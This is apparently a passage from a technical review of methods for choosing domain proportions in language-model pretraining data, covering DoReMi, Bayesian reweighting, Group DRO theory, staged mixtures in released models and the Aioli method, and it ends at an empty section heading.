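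Most of DoReMi's gain in downstream accuracy seems to come from using more web text. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, trained one-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens from 17 domains of The Pile. DoReMi's mixture averaged 47.9% over 13 tests, compared with 45.8% for the hand-set proportions. Training only on Pile-CC, a web text domain, gave 47.8% without any search. In the comparison of nine mixtures on Dolma, Held and colleagues ran DoReMi from three different starting mixtures, and UniMax, which requires no training, beat all three versions.

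Protecting the worst domain does not necessarily protect small domains. *DataFlex* (2026) compares DoReMi with Online Data Mixing on SlimPajama and finds that DoReMi favoured the domains with the most text, while Online Data Mixing gave more weight to StackExchange, arXiv and books. After 6 billion training tokens, DoReMi had the lowest overall loss. After 30 billion, Online Data Mixing had the lowest loss in most domains, but DoReMi had the highest MMLU score.

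### Unstable weights

The failure of the shorter run in the DoGE experiments is part of a wider problem with the stability of DoReMi's weights. Fan and colleagues found that the weights swung widely from step to step, and that their averages depended on how long the proxy trained. Between 10,000 and 50,000 steps, a domain's weight changed by 8 percentage points on average. The weights also depended on the proxy's size. Increasing it from 60 to 82 million parameters raised Common Crawl's weight from 27% to 38%, although a further increase to 124 million hardly changed it. DoGE's weights varied much less.

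Kang and colleagues again obtained different weights when they changed the starting mixture from uniform to LLaMA's proportions, or changed the number of training steps. They could not tell which set was best. DoReMi provides no score for comparing sets of weights, so choosing between two sets requires training a model on each and evaluating both, which is the kind of search DoReMi was meant to replace.

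Some movement in the weights is inevitable in a method of this kind, because raising a domain's weight makes the proxy learn that domain faster, which then lowers the weight. Random variation between batches adds to the movement. Yuan and colleagues point out that language models usually train on each text only once, so the noise in the measured losses never averages out over repeated passes. They consider this noise the main reason DoReMi needs such long proxy runs.

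### Bayesian Domain Reweighting

Their alternative, Bayesian Domain Reweighting (ByDoRe), learns a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single set of weights. Each training step of the proxy goes as follows:

1. Measure the proxy's current loss on a small batch from each domain.
2. Feed these losses to a small neural network, which outputs two positive numbers aᵢ and bᵢ for each domain. They define a distribution over mixtures in which domain i has an expected weight of (aᵢ/bᵢ) / Σⱼ (aⱼ/bⱼ).
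3. Draw a random mixture from the distribution, sample a batch of text with those proportions and update the proxy.
4. Adjust the small network so that its expected weights would have lowered the proxy's loss on a validation set. A penalty keeps the distribution from moving too far from one in which all mixtures are equally likely.

The full-size model is trained on the mixture given by the expected weights at the end of the search. Because the network responds to losses from every domain and the penalty discourages extreme distributions, one unusual batch has less influence than in DoReMi. When Yuan and colleagues removed the probability distribution and optimised the weights directly, the weights oscillated and ended up almost entirely on Pile-CC. That version also had no worst-case objective, so that objective cannot be the only cause of DoReMi's instability. When they compared resampling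 with reweighting during the search, resampling within each batch reached the lowest validation loss.

In the experiment with 17 domains, ByDoRe used a proxy model with one million parameters, trained on 0.4 billion tokens. By the paper's estimate, the search took about one ninetieth as much computation as DoReMi's. The resulting mixture was 59% Pile-CC and 31% Wikipedia, and the model trained on it averaged 48.5% over the 13 tests, against 47.9% for DoReMi and 48.2% for RegMix. In a harder test built around GitHub code and Enron emails, ByDoRe scored 38.4%, DoReMi 38.2% and RegMix 33.2%. DoReMi's accuracy was close to ByDoRe's both times, so ByDoRe's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation.

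ByDoRe is also not designed to protect the worst domain. In both experiments it minimised the loss on a validation set drawn from Pile-CC, so its weights, though stable, were chosen for a different objective. The method could in principle use a worst-case objective if the validation loss in the fourth step were replaced with the largest excess loss over several validation sets. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, and the largest of several noisy losses would vary more than the loss on one set.

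## What worst-group theory guarantees and where it fails

DoReMi's results are weak evidence for or against worst-group objectives. The theory of these objectives shows more clearly what they can achieve and what conditions a language model would have to meet.

### The guarantee on every mixture

Suppose a model θ has a loss of at most c on each of k groups. On a text collection that draws a share wᵢ from group i, its loss is

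Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(θ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ · c = c

If a model's loss is at most c on every group, its loss is also at most c on any mixture of the groups with weights w. For example, a model with losses of 1.2 on code, 2.0 on web pages and 2.2 on books has a loss of at most 2.2 on any mixture of the three. If c instead limits the excess loss over baselines bᵢ, the loss on the mixture is at most Σᵢ wᵢbᵢ + c, which is the baseline loss on that mixture plus c.

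The guarantee covers changes in the groups' shares of the data, but not changes in the data within a group. If the books group contains only novels, the guarantee does not cover textbooks, nor does it cover a language missing from the groups.

The measure of performance must also be an average over examples. Rolf and colleagues note that this rules out AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a classifier scores positives 0.9 and negatives 0.8 in one group, and positives 0.3 and negatives 0.2 in another. It ranks every pair correctly within each group, but in an equal mixture its AUROC is only 0.75, because it scores the second group's positives below the first group's negatives. Perplexity avoids this problem because it rises and falls with the average loss.

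### A game between a learner and an adversary

Minimising the worst-group loss is equivalent to a game in which a learner picks a model and an adversary picks the mixture of groups to test it on. Group DRO runs this game in small steps, with gradient updates for the learner and exponential weight updates for the adversary.

Let θₜ and qₜ be the model and the mixture in round t of T. The adversary's regret, ε_A, is how much higher the average loss would have been if the adversary had chosen the single worst group throughout. The learner's regret, ε_L, is how much lower the average loss would have been with the single best model for the same sequence of mixtures. With q̄ as the average mixture over all rounds, it follows that

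maxᵢ (1/T) Σₜ Lᵢ(θₜ)

≤ (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ qₜᵢ · Lᵢ(θₜ) + ε_A

≤ min over θ of Σᵢ q̄ᵢ · Lᵢ(θ) + ε_A + ε_L

≤ min over θ of maxᵢ Lᵢ(θ) + ε_A + ε_L

The first two steps use the definitions of regret, and the last uses the mixture guarantee again. If both regrets shrink towards zero, the models' average loss on the worst group approaches the lowest worst-group loss that any single model could achieve.

This guarantee covers the average over rounds, and the final model can be much worse. For example, a model with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 might have a loss of θ on one group and 1 − θ on the other. The best worst-group loss is 0.5, at θ = 0.5. A learner that always picks the best model for the current mixture jumps between 0 and 1 as the adversary shifts weight to whichever group has the higher loss. Every individual model has a worst-group loss of 1, but the average of the parameters approaches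 0.5. For this reason, users of the exponential update normally take the average of a player's choices as the solution instead of the last one, as *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) points out. In that paper, a player with I options needs about 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds to get within ε of the solution, where M is the largest possible loss. For an adversary choosing among 22 domains, with M = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 62,000 rounds.

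Averaging the parameters works only if the losses are convex, meaning that the loss at the average of several parameter settings is never higher than the average of their losses. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the averaged model may be useless. Keeping every θₜ and picking one at random for each query would avoid this but require storing thousands of models. The learner's regret is also harder to control, because gradient descent on a neural network may settle far from the best model for a mixture.

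### What researchers can prove for a single neuron

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, proved a guarantee for a single neuron, one of the simplest non-convex models. The neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to find weights with a low squared error on the worst of K groups, even if an opponent has corrupted some of the training labels.

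The algorithm finds a neuron whose error is at most C · OPT + ε, where OPT is the worst-group error of the best neuron. The error of the neuron found is measured on the mixture of groups where the best neuron does worst. The guarantee requires the inputs in every group to be well spread out. No efficient algorithm in this setting can avoid a constant factor C above 1, even with only one group.

However, the factor C in their proof is around a trillion when every parameter of the problem is set to 1 in the published formulas, and Cao and colleagues say they did not try to reduce it. The result shows that a worst-group guarantee does not require convexity, but it gives no useful bound for a real network. They also tried their weight update on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, where it raised average accuracy by about one point over DoReMi's update, mostly because of a single test.

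### How much extra data more groups require

Learning k groups separately takes k times as much data as learning one. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, proved that learning them together can take far less. With probability 1 − δ, their algorithm gets within ε of the best possible worst-group loss using on the order of

(log|H| + k · log(k/δ)) / ε²

examples, where |H| is the number of candidate models. Learning one group takes about log|H|/ε² examples, so extra groups add to the cost instead of multiplying it.

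The saving comes from reusing the adversary's examples. In each round, the learner needs one example from the current mixture. The adversary needs one example from each of the k groups to compare the model's losses, but it can reuse those k examples for the next k rounds. Each player therefore needs only about one new example per round on average.

For infinite sets of candidate models, the VC dimension d replaces log|H|. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) showed that about (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, which matches the known lower limit up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same bound. With d = 10,000, k = 20 groups and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, learning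 one group takes 4 million examples, learning all 20 separately takes 80 million, and learning them together takes 4.008 million.

A drawback of these algorithms is that they output a random choice among several models. If the output must be a single model from the original set, Zhang and colleagues proved that some problems require about dk/ε² examples, as many as learning every group separately. A majority vote of the models avoids the randomness, but its error can be up to twice as high. Averaging the models' parameters solves the problem when the loss is convex, but neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so a developer who trains one network cannot count on the full saving in examples.

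The algorithms must also decide where to draw examples as they learn, because nobody knows in advance which groups are difficult. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, studied how many rounds of such decisions are necessary. Their proof uses groups of very different difficulty. In a version with 100 groups, suppose that one needs 10,000 examples, ten need 1,000 each and the other 89 need 100 each:

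1. Draw 100 examples from every group, 10,000 in total. This is enough to learn the 89 easy groups.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from each of the 11 groups that remain, 11,000 in total. This is enough for ten of them.
3. Draw 10,000 examples from the last group.

The three rounds use 31,000 examples. A learner with only two rounds would have to skip a step and need at least 110,000. One that had to fix all the amounts in advance would need 10,000 from every group, or a million in total. These figures assume that some model can label all the groups perfectly. Without that assumption, the best known algorithm takes about √k rounds to achieve the lowest data requirement.

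These results suggest measuring how hard each domain is before dividing up the training data budget, then adjusting the division a few times. They also suggest that protecting one more domain need not take much more data, as long as a single model can do well on all of them. If the domains compete for the model's capacity, the lowest attainable worst-group loss rises, and no sampling method can prevent that. The bounds mostly concern binary classifiers, so they cannot be used to calculate token budgets.

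### Noisy groups

A worst-group objective based on raw loss concentrates on the group whose lowest attainable loss is highest, and doesn't account for how well the model does on the others. Suppose the lowest attainable losses are 3.0 on badly scanned documents, 2.0 on web pages and 1.2 on code. A model that reaches all three has a worst-group loss of 3.0, and scores the same under this objective as a model with losses of 3.0, 2.9 and 2.9.

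One remedy is to penalise the adversary for moving away from equal weights, as Cao and colleagues do. If the penalty is ν times the KL divergence from equal weights, the adversary's best choice is

qᵢ ∝ exp(Lᵢ / ν)

If the noisy group has a loss of 3.0 and the other two groups have losses of 2.0, the noisy group gets 58% of the weight with ν = 1 and 96% with ν = 0.25. As ν increases, the objective moves from the worst group's loss towards the ordinary average. The penalty limits how much weight a noisy group can get, but it also weakens the protection for a group that really needs more training.

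Subtracting each group's lowest attainable loss removes the noise itself, but estimating those baselines takes data. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, calculated how much, for groups that share the same best classifier but have some wrong labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even the best classifier has an error of 25%, and telling it apart from one with an error of 26% takes thousands of examples. A learner that wants to come within ε of each group's own best error, without knowing what that error is, needs at least on the order of

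d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε) + k · √d/ε

examples. With 50 groups, d = 400 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, learning the classifier takes 4,000 examples and testing it on every group takes 5,000. Not knowing the best errors adds another 10,000. If the goal is only to keep every group's error within ε of the noisiest group's best error, the last term disappears, but then the clean groups have little protection. Excess-loss objectives for language models also rely on baselines that developers have to estimate. It is plausible that they become harder to satisfy as the number of domains grows, although the proof does not cover them.

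### Models that fit all their training data

Group weights also stop having any effect if a model reaches zero loss on every training example, because its weighted training loss is then zero whatever the weights are.

The weights may not affect which solution training finds. This happens in a linear model with three parameters that predicts θ · x and is trained on two examples from different groups. The first example has inputs (1, 0, 1) and correct answer 1, and the second has inputs (0, 1, 1) and correct answer 0. Infinitely many settings of θ fit both examples, but gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the two input vectors, and the only such combination that fits both is θ = (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). Training ends there even if the second group's weight is a hundred times the first's, although the weights do change the path it takes.

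In practice, the effect depends on regularisation, meaning techniques such as weight decay that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Rolf and colleagues cite Byrd and Lipton's 2019 study of deep networks for this. Sagawa and colleagues, whose version of Group DRO became standard for neural networks, had found that strong regularisation was critical. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao repeated their experiments on bird photographs (Waterbirds), celebrity faces (CelebA) and pairs of sentences (MultiNLI), and added a version that resamples the groups instead of reweighting them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

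| Dataset and training | Ordinary training | Group DRO with reweighting | Version with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 21.3 | 84.6 | 89.4 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.7 | 88.9 |
| CelebA, strong weight decay | 37.8 | 86.7 | 88.8 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 66.3 | 66.6 | 70.3 |
| MultiNLI, stopped early | 66.0 | 77.7 | 43.1 |

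With standard settings, reweighting had almost no effect on two of the three datasets. Strong weight decay or early stopping made it effective again. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao conclude that reweighting makes the adversary too weak and that resampling is reliable with or without strong regularisation. The last row is an exception because resampling did much worse there than ordinary training. With standard settings, resampling also had lower average accuracy than reweighting, by about 2 percentage points on CelebA and 7 on MultiNLI.

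When a language model trains on most of its text only once, however, each batch is new to it, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. The loss also stays well above zero, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The domains still compete for the model's capacity, and their weights still matter, as they did when Li, Zhang and colleagues doubled the loss weight on mathematics.

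The problem can return when training repeats a small domain many times, or when a later training stage makes several passes over a small dataset. As the model memorises the repeated text, its training loss on that domain falls, even if its loss on new text from the domain is rising. Group DRO would then reduce the weight of a domain that the model still predicts poorly. Calculating the group weights from held-out text would avoid this error.

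### Collecting more data from a group or giving it more weight

Even when weights have an effect, they are a poor substitute for data, partly because they add variance. If one of two groups makes up 5% of the training examples but should count for half, and losses vary equally within both, the reweighted estimate of the loss has 5.3 times the variance of an estimate from an equal split. Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that, for a given target mixture, the most accurate estimate comes from taking more examples from groups with more variable losses, and weighting each example in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of its group's losses.

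They then tested how much reweighting can make up for a shortage of data, using the five datasets in which they varied the shares of two groups. On the two image datasets, they compared ordinary training, resampling to match the population and Group DRO. Resampling and Group DRO both helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data. Group DRO reduced the groups' losses more than resampling did, and sometimes lowered the average loss as well. Once the training data had good proportions, neither did much better than ordinary training. On the other three datasets, where they used simpler models, reweighting had little effect on two and increased the loss on the third.

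For most language-model domains, developers have more text than they can use, so resampling amounts to collecting more data. The two differ for scarce domains, where a higher share only repeats the same text.

How much a group gains from its own data also varies. Rolf and colleagues modelled the loss on group g as

σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

where n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total number from all groups, and δ_g is the floor. The other constants describe how useful each kind of data is. When they fitted the formula with separate exponents for each group, images of animals had p = 0.47 and no measurable benefit from images of vehicles. Doubling the animal images would therefore reduce the part of the error above the floor by 28%. For reviews of history books, the term for the group's own data was tiny. With 10,000 history reviews out of 20,000 in total,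 it comes to about 0.01, compared with 0.16 for the term that depends on all reviews. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into individual constants, because quite different values can fit the same data.

### Groups that do not respond to more data

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter*, looked for a way to predict which groups benefit from a larger share of the training data. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and coloured handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned each classifier on 11 datasets of equal size, raising one subgroup's share from 0% in the first dataset to 100% in the last, in steps of ten percentage points.

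For some subgroups, accuracy did not depend on their share of the fine-tuning data. The X-ray classifier was equally accurate on older patients whether it was fine-tuned only on older patients or on none. But the skin classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. The usual explanations did not predict these differences. Subgroups that were rare in the original training data, or on which the model did badly at first, did not consistently gain more from a larger share.

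The best predictor was how differently the model represents the subgroups internally. Alloula and colleagues measured this difference between two subgroups with the same correct answer using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most ε and only the model's last layer changes, changing the subgroups' shares alters a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

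For example, a model that sorts digits into odd and even can ignore their colour, but it has to distinguish a 3 from an 8. Changing the proportions of red and green digits had almost no effect on accuracy, while removing the digits above or below five from the fine-tuning data sharply lowered accuracy on those digits. The estimated distances were about 0.17 for the two ranges of digits and about 0.085 for the colours. The bound is too loose to be of much practical use, since even a distance of 0.085 allows a change of 17 percentage points. The correlation between distance and sensitivity is more informative. It was between 0.60 and 0.95 for two large pretrained models for X-rays, although it fell as low as 0.33 in some experiments with networks that were fully fine-tuned or trained from scratch.

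For the two X-ray models, the method correctly predicted that balancing the data by imaging procedure or camera position would help more than balancing it by gender or ethnicity. The gain was only two to three percentage points. Alloula and colleagues suggest applying the method to language-model mixtures but did not test this.

Any method that gives more weight to high losses will keep raising the weight of an unresponsive group, because the group's loss doesn't fall. The same happens with a noisy group, but for an unresponsive group a better model might exist. The group might need cleaner labels, a larger model or text from a different domain. A developer who has already trained a swarm of proxy models can check for unresponsive groups directly. If a domain's loss hardly changes with its share across the swarm, a worst-group objective should not be allowed to raise that share much.

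### People and topics hidden inside a group

A low average loss on a group can hide a very high loss on a small part of it. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.9 on 99% of a domain and 11.9 on the rest, which is close to the loss from random guessing with a large vocabulary. The domain's average loss is 2.0, only 0.1 higher than if the model had learned the remaining 1% equally well, so the failure would barely change a worst-group objective. Defining the groups by website, for example, does little to protect a dialect that makes up 1% of the text on every site.

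Rolf and colleagues found that even sensible groups can contain important differences. They grouped skin-lesion images by the medical study they came from. Removing one study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, raised the AUROC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. When they divided two of the studies further, they found strong interactions between the parts. Alloula and colleagues similarly caution that, in their own results, a model unaffected by the balance of white and non-white patients may still be affected by the balance of more specific ethnic groups.

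Smaller groups reduce this risk but make the largest loss a noisier measure. A practical compromise is to train with a moderate number of domains and evaluate the model on much smaller groups. Developers can then split a domain when the model does far worse on one part of it than on the rest and there is enough held-out text to confirm the difference.

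## Changing the proportions during training

So far, the mixture has been a single set of weights used throughout training, which Chen, Miao and colleagues call static mixing. In dynamic mixing, the weights change during training, either in stages that developers plan in advance or through an algorithm that updates them based on measurements of the model.

### Why the best mixture may change

Models tend to forget what they were trained on early. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured this with the setup of their loss-weight experiment from the first section, a 7:1 split of knowledge and mathematics text. They trained the model on the two either one after the other or mixed throughout. They repeated the comparison with AdamW, Muon and their own ActGD, which are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. Each cell gives the MMLU score, then the GSM8K score.

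| Order | AdamW | Muon | ActGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then mathematics | 30.57 / 18.35 | 29.45 / 36.62 | 30.97 / 11.45 |
| Mathematics, then knowledge | 32.28 / 0.83 | 31.78 / 0.76 | 31.95 / 0.61 |
| Mixed throughout | 31.30 / 21.91 | 31.40 / 27.67 | 31.82 / 28.58 |

Models trained on the mathematics first had lost almost all of that ability by the end. With Muon, the GSM8K score fell from 18.5 just before the switch to 0.76 at the end. This order was also at a disadvantage because the whole mathematics stage fell within the warm-up, when the learning rate (the size of the updates) is still rising. Training on the mathematics last gave a higher GSM8K score than mixing only with Muon, and it lowered the MMLU score with all three optimisers. A complete switch from one domain to another is therefore a poor plan, and most developers of released models change the proportions more gradually.

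Good specialised text is also scarce. Ten billion tokens of mathematics make up 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token run, but 10% of a final stage of 100 billion tokens, without repeating any of them. Domains whose loss falls slowly also make up more of the remaining loss later in training, as in the BiMix law.

However, the best weights do not always change during training. Chen, Hu and colleagues split a short training run into two halves and tried nine mixtures in each, which took 81 runs for each pair of domains. For arXiv papers and StackExchange, 40% papers was best in both halves. The best schedule went from 30% to 60% books for books and StackExchange, and from 30% to 60% code for GitHub code and C4, a filtered web crawl.

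The GitHub result suggests that algorithms that look only one step ahead can miss the best schedule. Picking the best mixture for the first half of training, and then the best mixture for the second half given that choice, led to 60% code followed by 40%. This was the reverse of the best schedule and gave a perplexity of 36.5 instead of 34.7. For the other two pairs, choosing step by step did find the best schedule. All of these runs used a single random seed.

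### Planned stages in released models

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters and gives the proportions for each stage.

| Stage | Position in training | Web | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8T tokens | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| 2 | 8T to 10T | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 10T to 11.1T | 63% | 24% | 13% |

The first stage builds general abilities. The second adds better code and mathematics while keeping good coverage of the web, and the third increases the code and mathematics again and adds instruction and reasoning datasets. The third stage coincides with the last tenth of training, when the learning rate falls to zero. That tenth contained about a quarter of all the mathematics used in training. Hugging Face chose the proportions by training models of the same size on 50 to 100 billion tokens each, less than 1% of the full run. It did not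 report a comparison with a fixed mixture that has the same totals, so the benefit of the timing is unknown.

Ettinger and colleagues also used three stages for Olmo 3. During the first, pretraining, the learning rate fell to about a tenth of its peak. The second, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens and combined the best of the pretraining text with mathematics and programming problems, questions and answers, and examples of following instructions. The last stage mixed the midtraining data with long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, the last two stages made up about 3.5% of training.

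The supply of specialised text limits how long a late stage can be. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), about the previous generation of these models, lists midtraining mixtures of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. The developers wanted roughly the same proportions in each, so they used their mathematics collection once, twice and four times, but the share of mathematics still fell from 20.8% to 17.5% and then 10.8%. They also trained three copies of a model on the same mixture in different orders and averaged their parameters. The averaged model was always at least as good as any single copy.

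Other recipes follow the same pattern. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes three stages of about 14, 6 and 2 trillion tokens, each with more high-quality mathematics and code than the last. The developers reason that a model mainly acquires broad knowledge in the first stage, when variety matters more than quality, so they search for optimal weights only in the second and third. The mixture changed much more sharply for the models in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), which were first trained on four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. The pool for the second stage contained 28% instruction-style data, 22% specialised data such as synthetic reasoning, 21% code and 10% mathematics. Most of the rest was synthetic web text.

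Developers of multilingual models can change the temperature instead of setting each weight. Chen, Miao and colleagues report that mmBERT, one such model, was trained at temperatures of 1.43, 2.00 and 3.33 in turn. In the invented corpus from the first section, the same temperatures would raise the share of papers from 10% to 15% and then 21%.

A late stage can also damage earlier abilities. After the main training of SmolLM3, Hugging Face trained it on longer texts and then on 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples. The reasoning stage made the model worse at handling long texts, and the developers restored this ability by averaging the model's parameters with those of an earlier version. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model whose midtraining raises the maximum text length from 16,000 tokens to 64,000 and then 256,000. The last stage still includes shorter texts so that the model does not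 lose its ability to handle them. Over these stages, knowledge text rises from 10.5% to 14.2% of the mixture, and records of a model using tools rise from 1.5% to 3.3%.

Developers sometimes end a training stage earlier than planned. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the model's first stage ended after 6.4 trillion of about 8 trillion scheduled tokens, so the published percentages describe the planned mixture and do not exactly match the data used in training.

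*Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) describes a compromise between planning and automation in which the weights change once, at a fixed time. The model trains on a uniform mixture of five domains for the first 20% of the run. The developers then briefly train five small add-ons to the model, each on text that is 90% from one domain. They average the add-ons in 20 random proportions to get 20 approximate models without further training. They fit the log-linear law to the losses of these models and use the resulting mixture for the remaining 80% of the run.

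### The signals behind automatic updates

Fully automatic methods change the weights many times, and differ mainly in what they measure:

- Skill-It uses the influence of domains on one another. Before the main run, it trains one model on each domain alone and records how far the loss on every domain falls. During the main run, a domain gains weight if its text lowered losses that are still high.
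- DoGE compares gradients, because a small update on a domain's text lowers the validation losses whose gradients point the same way.
- Online Data Mixing (ODM) treats the domains as slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. It draws each batch from one domain and takes the loss on that batch, divided by the domain's probability of being chosen, as the reward. A running average of the rewards determines the weights, and each domain keeps a minimum probability.
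- ADO (Adaptive Data Optimization) fits a learning curve to each domain's loss while the model trains. It favours domains where the curve predicts that more text will lower the loss quickly.
- PiKE looks at the size and noise of each domain's gradient. It favours domains with large gradients that vary little between batches, on the assumption that gradients from different domains seldom conflict.

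DoGE, like DoReMi, updates the mixture weights while training a proxy model, then trains the final model on the average of those weights. The other four change the proportions while the main model trains.

### One rule with different matrices

Chen, Hu and colleagues showed that Skill-It, DoGE and DoReMi all follow one update rule. It assumes that over a short round of training, the loss on domain i changes as

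Lᵢ(after) = Lᵢ(before) − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · qⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is how much the loss on domain i would fall if the whole round used text from domain j. The total fall over all domains is Σⱼ qⱼ · (Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ). The sum in brackets adds up column j of the matrix A and gives the total benefit of text from domain j, both to itself and to the other domains. The weights then change as in Group DRO, with these column sums in place of the excess losses:

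qⱼ ← qⱼ · exp(η · Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ) / Z

where Z makes the weights sum to one. Taken literally, the first equation says to spend the whole round on the domain with the largest column sum. But the straight-line relationship breaks down when a domain gets no text at all, and the gradual update avoids such extremes.

The next table gives the matrix each method uses for m domains. Aioli is the method Chen, Hu and colleagues built from the framework.

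| Method | Aᵢⱼ | Extra full-length runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-It | Current loss on i, times the relative fall in that loss when training on j alone | m |
| DoGE | Dot product of the gradients of the validation loss on i and the training loss on j | 1 |
| DoReMi | Excess loss on i, clipped at zero, if i = j; otherwise 0 | 2 |
| Aioli | Estimated from changes in loss during the run | 0 |

(The paper's table has a minimum in DoReMi's entry where the proof correctly has a maximum.) ADO's matrix is also diagonal, so it is zero wherever i and j differ. ODM does not fit exactly because of its smoothing and minimum probabilities, but it resembles DoReMi with raw loss instead of excess loss.

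DoReMi still aims to lower the worst excess loss. Under the framework, the same updates would minimise the average only if each domain's excess loss were proportional to the total benefit of training on its text.

### What a diagonal matrix leaves out

Using a diagonal matrix means assuming that training on text from one domain never helps or harms performance on another. To test this, Chen, Hu and colleagues trained a model on 60% GitHub and 40% C4 for 2,000 steps, tried various mixtures for the next 100 steps, and fitted the matrix to the changes in loss.

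| | Text from GitHub | Text from C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in GitHub loss | 0.119 | 0.027 |
| Fall in C4 loss | −0.010 | 0.104 |
| Total benefit | 0.109 | 0.131 |
| Benefit with a diagonal matrix | 0.135 | 0.098 |

Training on web text slightly lowered the loss on code, while training on code slightly raised the loss on web text. The full matrix therefore favours web text, but a diagonal matrix fitted to the same runs favours code and would move the weights in the wrong direction. The same reversal occurred with arXiv papers and StackExchange.

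### How Aioli measures the matrix

Aioli divides training into 20 rounds and spends the first part of each on measurement. With two domains, it alternates in random order between short intervals on two mixtures, 62.5/37.5 and 37.5/62.5, and records how the validation losses change. Suppose the loss on code falls by 0.08 on average with the code-heavy mixture and by 0.06 with the web-heavy one. Then

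0.625 · A₁₁ + 0.375 · A₁₂ = 0.08

0.375 · A₁₁ + 0.625 · A₁₂ = 0.06

which gives A₁₁ = 0.11 and A₁₂ = 0.03. The changes in the loss on web text give the second row in the same way. Aioli then rescales the matrix, because the loss falls more slowly later in training and the updates would otherwise shrink. It updates the weights and uses them for the rest of the round.

The measurements require no separate training runs, since the model also learns from the text in those intervals. But they take up about 13% of each round with two domains and 29% with three, which leaves less training on the chosen mixture, and the repeated evaluations need extra computation.

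### The comparison with a uniform mixture

Chen, Hu and colleagues compared these methods on models with 160 million parameters, using six combinations of domains from SlimPajama. The first row shows the average test perplexity with a uniform mixture, and the other rows show the change from that baseline, so negative numbers are improvements. Grid search trains on ten mixtures and keeps the best. SE stands for StackExchange and CC for Common Crawl.

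| Method | arXiv, SE | GitHub, C4 | Books, SE | arXiv, books, SE | CC, GitHub, Wikipedia | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.53 | 35.99 | 47.19 | 35.11 | 41.58 | 26.43 |
| Grid search | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.65 | −0.25 | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| Log-linear law | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.64 | −0.60 | +0.24 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | −0.33 | +0.55 | −0.73 | −0.57 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| DoReMi | −0.31 | +5.30 | −0.22 | −0.39 | +6.90 | +0.70 |
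| DoGE | +0.42 | +0.18 | −0.68 | +1.84 | +0.60 | +0.95 |
| Aioli | −0.21 | −0.34 | −0.44 | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

Aioli beat the uniform mixture in every setting, by 0.27 points on average. None of the earlier methods did, although all of them used extra training runs. Skill-It came close, gaining 0.24 points on average and failing to beat the uniform mixture in only one setting. Aioli had the best result in only two settings, both by a small margin over Skill-It, so its main advantages are that it avoids bad results and needs no extra runs.

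It also lowers perplexity by only 0.5% to 1.2%. It is probably reliable partly because it stays close to the uniform mixture. In one run on all seven domains, each domain's average share over training was between 14.0% and 14.4%, compared with 14.3% for an equal share.

DoReMi's two large failures both involve GitHub. In the runs whose weights Chen, Hu and colleagues report, it gave code an average of 86% alongside C4 and 71% alongside Common Crawl and Wikipedia. The values on the diagonal of DoReMi's matrix seem to be a larger problem than the zeros elsewhere in it, because Aioli restricted to a diagonal matrix still beat the uniform mixture in all six settings, by 0.23 points on average. These values are based on excess loss, which measures how far the proxy is behind the reference model. That can be very different from how much the next batch of text will help.

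A version of Aioli that measured the matrix only once, at the start, gained 0.14 points on average. Repeated updates therefore account for about half of Aioli's average gain, though the single-measurement version did better in the setting with all seven domains.

Chen, Hu and colleagues also used Aioli to correct mixtures found on runs that were too short. They limited each of the other five methods to half a training run in total for finding its weights, then switched to Aioli partway through the final run. This lowered perplexity in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average. The largest drop was from 37.7 to 25.7, for a mixture found with the log-linear law. Some of the improvement comes from abandoning bad weights, since Aioli starts again from a uniform mixture.

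### How far results at this size reach

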